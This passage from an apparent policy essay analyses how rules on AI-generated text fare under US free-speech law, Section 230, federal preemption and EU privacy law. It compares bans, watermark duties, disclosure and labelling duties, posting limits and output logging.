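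**Account verification** targets people who pretend to be many people. It can require as little as a phone number or as much as an identity document. A strict check makes it very hard to create 500 invented residents, but it also excludes people without documents and endangers those who need anonymity, such as whistleblowers. A platform may not need to learn who someone is. Knott and colleagues mention the German identity card as a possible model for confirming that content comes from an individual person without revealing which one. Verification can't show that the person wrote the post, but preventing false crowds doesn't require that.

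**Google's policy on mass-produced pages** applies the same principle to search. Since March 2024, its spam rules have prohibited "scaled content abuse" (generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than help users). The rule applies no matter how the pages were made, and Google can rank offending sites lower or omit them from its results. This fits its broader policy, which Knott and colleagues describe as ranking content by quality regardless of origin.

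Suppose a company publishes AI summaries of council meetings in 500 towns. If the summaries are accurate and nobody else reports the votes, the pages are useful and the policy shouldn't apply to them. If the company publishes 500 nearly identical pages with only the town's name changed, the policy applies, even if low-paid workers wrote them all. A rule that ranked AI sites lower would penalize the useful summaries along with the AI-generated copies, and it would miss copies written by people.

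Google said in April 2024 that its changes that spring had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%. Google measured this itself, and the figure covers changes to ranking as well as the spam rules. The test is also vague, because somebody at Google has to judge a site's main purpose and its value to users. A publisher that loses most of its visitors because of that judgment may have no independent body to appeal to. Legislators who rely on conduct rules should therefore require platforms to give reasons and hear appeals, just as for AI flags.

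These rules address several harms that AI labels don't. If each of the 500 protest letters carried a label, the council would know that a model wrote them, but not that one person had sent them all. Limits and verification deal with that problem directly. They also work against hired commenters, copied reviews and scraped websites, none of which require AI. Because they depend on accounts and patterns of publication, they can work on posts far too short for any text detector.

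Account verification and posting limits don't stop a columnist from publishing one AI-written article a week under her own name, or a real resident from posting a single false story that a model generated. A verified account that stays well below every limit can still mislead readers about who wrote the text, and the platform has little to rely on except the writer's declaration.

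## Checking the rule against free speech and privacy

A law that requires a columnist to disclose her use of AI, or a platform to label her column, compels speech. In the United States, the columnist or the platform can ask a court to block the law under the First Amendment. The First Amendment restricts only government, so a magazine or a private university can ban AI writing without meeting any of the tests below.

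The main American rulings so far concern deepfakes, training data and content moderation, so we can only predict from those cases how courts would treat a rule on AI-generated text.

### How courts test a law on speech

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests, and a law's chances depend heavily on which one a court picks:

- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law restricts speech because of its content or dictates what somebody must say. The government needs a compelling interest and must use the least restrictive means of serving it. Few laws survive.
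- The *Central Hudson* test covers commercial speech, such as advertising. The government needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without being more extensive than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test, the most lenient, covers some compulsory disclosures in commerce. The statement must be "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

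In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose that they might still owe court costs. Courts later applied the lenient test to most factual disclosures by businesses.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the lenient test for factual, uncontroversial disclosures to a California law that made crisis pregnancy centres, which oppose abortion, tell visitors about state services that included abortion. The Court called abortion "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Companies now argue that many other facts are controversial too. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, allowed a required notice about radiation from mobile phones but blocked warnings that the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate might cause cancer, because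 scientists disagree about the risk.

Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are warier of disclosures that make a product look harmful than of those that explain how it works. The label "AI-generated" could count as either. It states a fact about how the text was made, but a publisher could cite Schilke and Reimann's experiments to show that it also reduces readers' trust in the publisher.

### Four rules compared

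| Rule | Whose speech it affects | Probable test | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on writing certain text with AI | Restricts the writer, and readers who want the text | Strict scrutiny | Poor |
| Duty on developers to watermark | Compels the AI company, if a watermark counts as speech | *Central Hudson*, possibly *Zauderer* | Fair |
| Duty on writers to disclose | Compels the writer or publisher | Strict scrutiny for news and politics, a commercial test for advertising | Poor for news, better for advertising |
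| Duty on platforms to label | Compels the platform, and attaches a message to the writer's post | Unsettled; probably strict scrutiny if the platform has to judge the text | Poor, but better for passing on existing marks |

If a state banned using AI to write about election candidates, a court would probably apply strict scrutiny because the ban depends on the topic. The nearest precedent is *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), about California's AB 2839, which restricted deceptive digital audio and video about candidates and elections. Christopher Kohls had posted a parody video that used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice. Judge John Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, but held the law unconstitutional. The law covered content that could harm a candidate but not content that flattered one, and it let almost anyone who received the content sue. California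 also had less restrictive options, such as existing defamation law, fact-checking, or a narrower ban on false statements about when, where and how to vote.

A ban on false voting information would work equally well for text and wouldn't need to mention AI. *Kohls* therefore gives legislators a constitutional reason to regulate the harm, as the FTC does with fake reviews. In *The Deepfake Challenge*, Ball (2024) had already advised states to punish people who provably distribute deepfakes with malicious intent, rather than try to stop anyone from making them. A ban on all AI writing would avoid singling out a topic, but it would prohibit so much harmless writing that it would probably fail even a more lenient test.

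A duty to watermark is more likely to survive a free-speech challenge because a watermark barely resembles a statement. If it leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged, it adds nothing that readers can see. A green-list watermark alters the model's choice of words, so a company could object more convincingly to a law that required one.

If courts do treat a watermark as a compelled disclosure, the closest case is *X.AI v. Bonta*. It concerns California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Judge Jesus Bernal considered the summaries commercial speech because they help people choose between models. He applied *Central Hudson*, reasoning that the Supreme Court has made little use of *Zauderer* outside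 misleading advertising. In March 2026 he refused to block the law while the case continued, but he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to overturn that refusal on 18 November, and the court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

Under *Central Hudson*, a state would have to prove that its watermark law directly advances a substantial interest. A company could respond by citing OpenAI's figures, in which detection falls to 17% once a quarter of the words have changed. Bernal noted that "consumer curiosity" alone is generally not enough, so a legislature that only wants readers to know how a text was produced would have a weaker case than one that wants to prevent deception.

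Disclosure duties on writers can cover non-commercial speech, such as a letter about the car park or a news article, even if the newspaper is a business. Courts would therefore probably apply strict scrutiny. AB 2839 let people publish satire if they added a disclaimer, but Mendez found that this would "kill the joke", according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) from the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls. A label on the council article wouldn't spoil a joke, but New York's news bill, if it becomes law, would probably still face strict scrutiny. It could also be challenged as vague because it doesn't define "substantially", and vagueness was another ground for Mendez's ruling.

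Writers also have some right to stay anonymous. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with a woman Ohio had fined over leaflets against a school tax, some of them unsigned. It called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority". An AI label doesn't name the writer, so *McIntyre* doesn't rule it out, but enforcing the label could expose her. If the state accuses an anonymous writer of leaving it off, she may have to come forward with her drafts to prove she wrote the text herself. *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?* (Branum, 2026) cites Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo for a similar objection to laws on bots.

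Platforms can rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws limiting how they moderate political content. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because of how the platforms' associations had framed their challenge, but it made clear that the First Amendment protects moderation, according to Masnick (2026). The Florida case is now heading for trial. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit also blocked a California law requiring social networks to report how they handle subjects such as hate speech and misinformation.

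A duty to label posts suspected of being AI-generated would similarly make a platform announce a judgement about someone else's writing. Passing on a mark already in a file requires no judgement, so a court is more likely to treat it as a factual disclosure.

The law on reducing a post's reach is less settled. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose treated blocking speech as protected and recommending it as unprotected, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which criticizes the ruling. If other courts agree, legislators will have more freedom to regulate recommendations than removals.

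### Is AI output speech at all?

Some scholars would avoid much of this by denying that a model's output is speech. Branum, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, describes three versions of the argument. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy point out that nobody can be sure of a model's words while it is producing them. Peter Salib thinks the output is not the protected speech of the model, the developer or the user. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that models do not intend to communicate.

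The best-known ruling leaves open whether a chatbot's output is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was a suit by the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died after months of conversations with an AI character. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the case proceed, saying she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". But she let the company assert its users' right to receive that output, as AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* reports. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court will review her ruling.

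Companies still raise the free speech defence elsewhere. In October 2026, a widow suing OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University argued that the company couldn't rely on the First Amendment, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

FIRE, a free-speech group, argues that *Garcia* broke with a tradition of applying the First Amendment to new ways of communicating. Barthold (2026) thinks, in *AI and the First Amendment*, that protecting AI output is clearly better than letting the government decide what a model may produce. Branum said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that without protection, nothing would stop a government from allowing chatbots to produce only text that recognises two genders.

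The dispute matters less than it seems to for published text. An editor who publishes the council article has chosen its words, even if a model generated them. A resident who reads and signs a generated letter has adopted it as his own. The no-speech argument is more plausible when no person chooses or adopts the text before it reaches the reader, as with a chatbot's reply or a bot that posts by itself.

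In her Lawfare article, Branum argues that denying protection to machine output would also burden people who write every word themselves. The law would have to ask whether a person wrote, selected, edited or adopted the text, which can't be determined from the words alone. Platforms with legal duties over machine text would therefore look for a test they can apply to millions of posts, and the easiest is whether a real person controls the account. People would then have to prove that they are real people before posting, although a verified person can still post a model's text.

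The first half of this argument is sound, because even a perfect detector couldn't show that somebody had adopted the words. Branum's evidence against detectors is old, though, and includes a classifier that OpenAI withdrew in 2023. The second half is a prediction. Branum accepts that a court can examine prompts and edits in a single lawsuit, and that a law about a known chatbot company doesn't raise the problem.

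The Supreme Court's recent decision in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* makes her prediction more plausible. The Court upheld a Texas law that makes adults prove their age before viewing certain sexual material online. It applied intermediate scrutiny because it saw the burden on adults as a side effect of keeping the material from minors, who have no right to it. A state could likewise defend making people prove they are human as a side effect of filtering out unprotected machine text. Twenty-five states now require such age checks, but the checks put privacy at risk. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed a breach that may have exposed about 70,000 images of identity documents.

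### What Section 230 protects

Congress gave online services another protection in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating a service or its users as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a resident posts a defamatory letter about the car park's developer, the developer can generally sue the resident but not the social network. The network is protected whether the resident wrote the letter or had a model write it. Section 230 does not protect the news site for the council article, because the article is the site's own content.

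It is unclear whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's replies. The model composes new text, so the company looks more like an author than a host. According to Branum, no court had decided the point by August 2026, and the lawmakers who wrote the statute have said that it shouldn't apply. In any case, AI companies can't count on a quick end to suits over these replies. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google lost its attempt to end a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over statements its AI made.

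Section 230 also overrides inconsistent state laws, which limits the duties states can give platforms. In August 2025 Mendez used it to strike down another California law, AB 2655, which would have required large platforms to block deceptive election content. California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and the platforms have asked the court to uphold the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. A state law that made platforms liable for missing AI text would be open to the same challenge, but a federal law wouldn't, because Congress can make exceptions to its own statute. Congress could also repeal Section 230, as a Senate bill from December 2025 proposes.

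If a platform wrongly labels a resident's post as AI-generated and she sues, Section 230 might not protect the platform, because the label is its own statement. A compulsory labelling law could therefore expose platforms to lawsuits that they now avoid by not labelling posts.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Federal law can still override a state rule that satisfies the First Amendment. The main attempts to override state AI laws have come from the executive branch, and none is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a policy statement that would treat state laws like Colorado's AI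 Act as overridden where they conflict with federal regulation.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, replies that neither the president nor the FTC can override state law. The group is right that an executive order can't repeal a state statute, but a state may back down before a court rules. Colorado replaced its law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department.

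Congress has the power to override state laws. The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that their June draft proposed overriding state laws for three years. The bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep laws that protect people more than the bill does.

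Under that wording, a state could still require newspapers to disclose AI use, because the bill preserves rules for deployers and users. Duties on platforms also seem safe unless the platform is regulated as an AI developer. A watermark duty is at greater risk because it applies to developers, though it isn't obviously "risk transparency". A state that wants a watermark duty should define it as a rule about marking outputs and keep it separate from any duty to report on a model's risks.

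### What a log reveals, and how EU law weighs it

Free-speech law mostly concerns what people say to others, but privacy law also covers what they write and never send. A log for the council article would contain every draft the reporter rejected. If the service stored her requests too, it would have her notes, perhaps including the name of an official who spoke in confidence. Other people's logs would contain medical symptoms, family quarrels and complaints to employers that they decided not to send.

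A court can prevent a company from deleting these records as promised. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, because news publishers suing the company over copyright wanted them as possible evidence.

The EU's code of practice keeps the user's identity out of the marks. A watermark could technically include it, since 30 binary digits are enough to distinguish a billion accounts, though it would need more text to carry them. But the mark goes wherever the text goes, so anyone who could read it could trace an anonymous letter to its writer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets organisations process only the personal data that their purpose requires, and showing that a machine wrote a text doesn't require the user's identity.

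The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life, personal data and freedom of expression, and none of these rights automatically outranks the others. A law that limits one of them must leave the essence of that right intact, serve a genuine public aim and go no further than necessary. EU law has no equivalent of the three American tests. The GDPR requires member states to make exemptions for journalism and for academic, artistic and literary writing where needed to protect expression. National law can therefore let a reporter refuse an official's demand to see what her notes contain about him.

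A law that made AI services log everyone's outputs would have trouble meeting this standard. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of everybody's calls and messages for at least six months. Those records showed who had contacted whom, and when, but not what they said. Logging outputs would be more intrusive because it would record the text itself. A watermark that doesn't identify the user is much easier to justify, and so is a labelling rule that exempts newspapers that check their own articles.

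### Is regulating drafts worse than regulating publication?

The case for leaving private drafting alone has five premises:

1. People write partly to find out what they think, and they throw much of it away.
2. A draft that nobody else sees can't deceive a reader, cheat a buyer or overwhelm a council clerk.
3. Enforcing a rule on drafts requires somebody, or some software, to look at them.
4. People who expect to be watched write more cautiously, even when they have done nothing wrong.
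5. A rule on publication can reach the harmful texts without touching the rest.

The first two are hard to dispute. Even with homework, the deception happens when the student hands it in. The third and fourth count heavily against banning AI writing, requiring logs, and letting schools routinely collect keystroke records. The fifth is the weakest, because a publisher or platform often can't tell where an unmarked text came from.

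Supporters of marking can add that an invisible mark restricts nobody, since a resident can still ask for any letter he likes and send, rewrite or delete it. The mark contains no name, and it reveals nothing until he shows the letter to someone with a detector. The third and fourth premises mostly fail for that kind of mark because no one has to read his drafts.

The rule does restrict writers somewhat. A writer who can't switch the watermark off can't choose to keep quiet about AI help. If a clerk starts ignoring watermarked letters, honest users of AI will be ignored too. Anonymous writers run a bigger risk because the watermark identifies the company whose model processed the text, so an investigator knows whose logs to demand. If the company has kept the conversation, the investigator can search for a distinctive sentence and may find the account.

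A mark that doesn't name the writer protects her only if the company keeps no searchable record of what she wrote. A law that requires marking should leave companies free to delete their logs, and should require a court order before anyone uses a log to identify the writer of a marked text.
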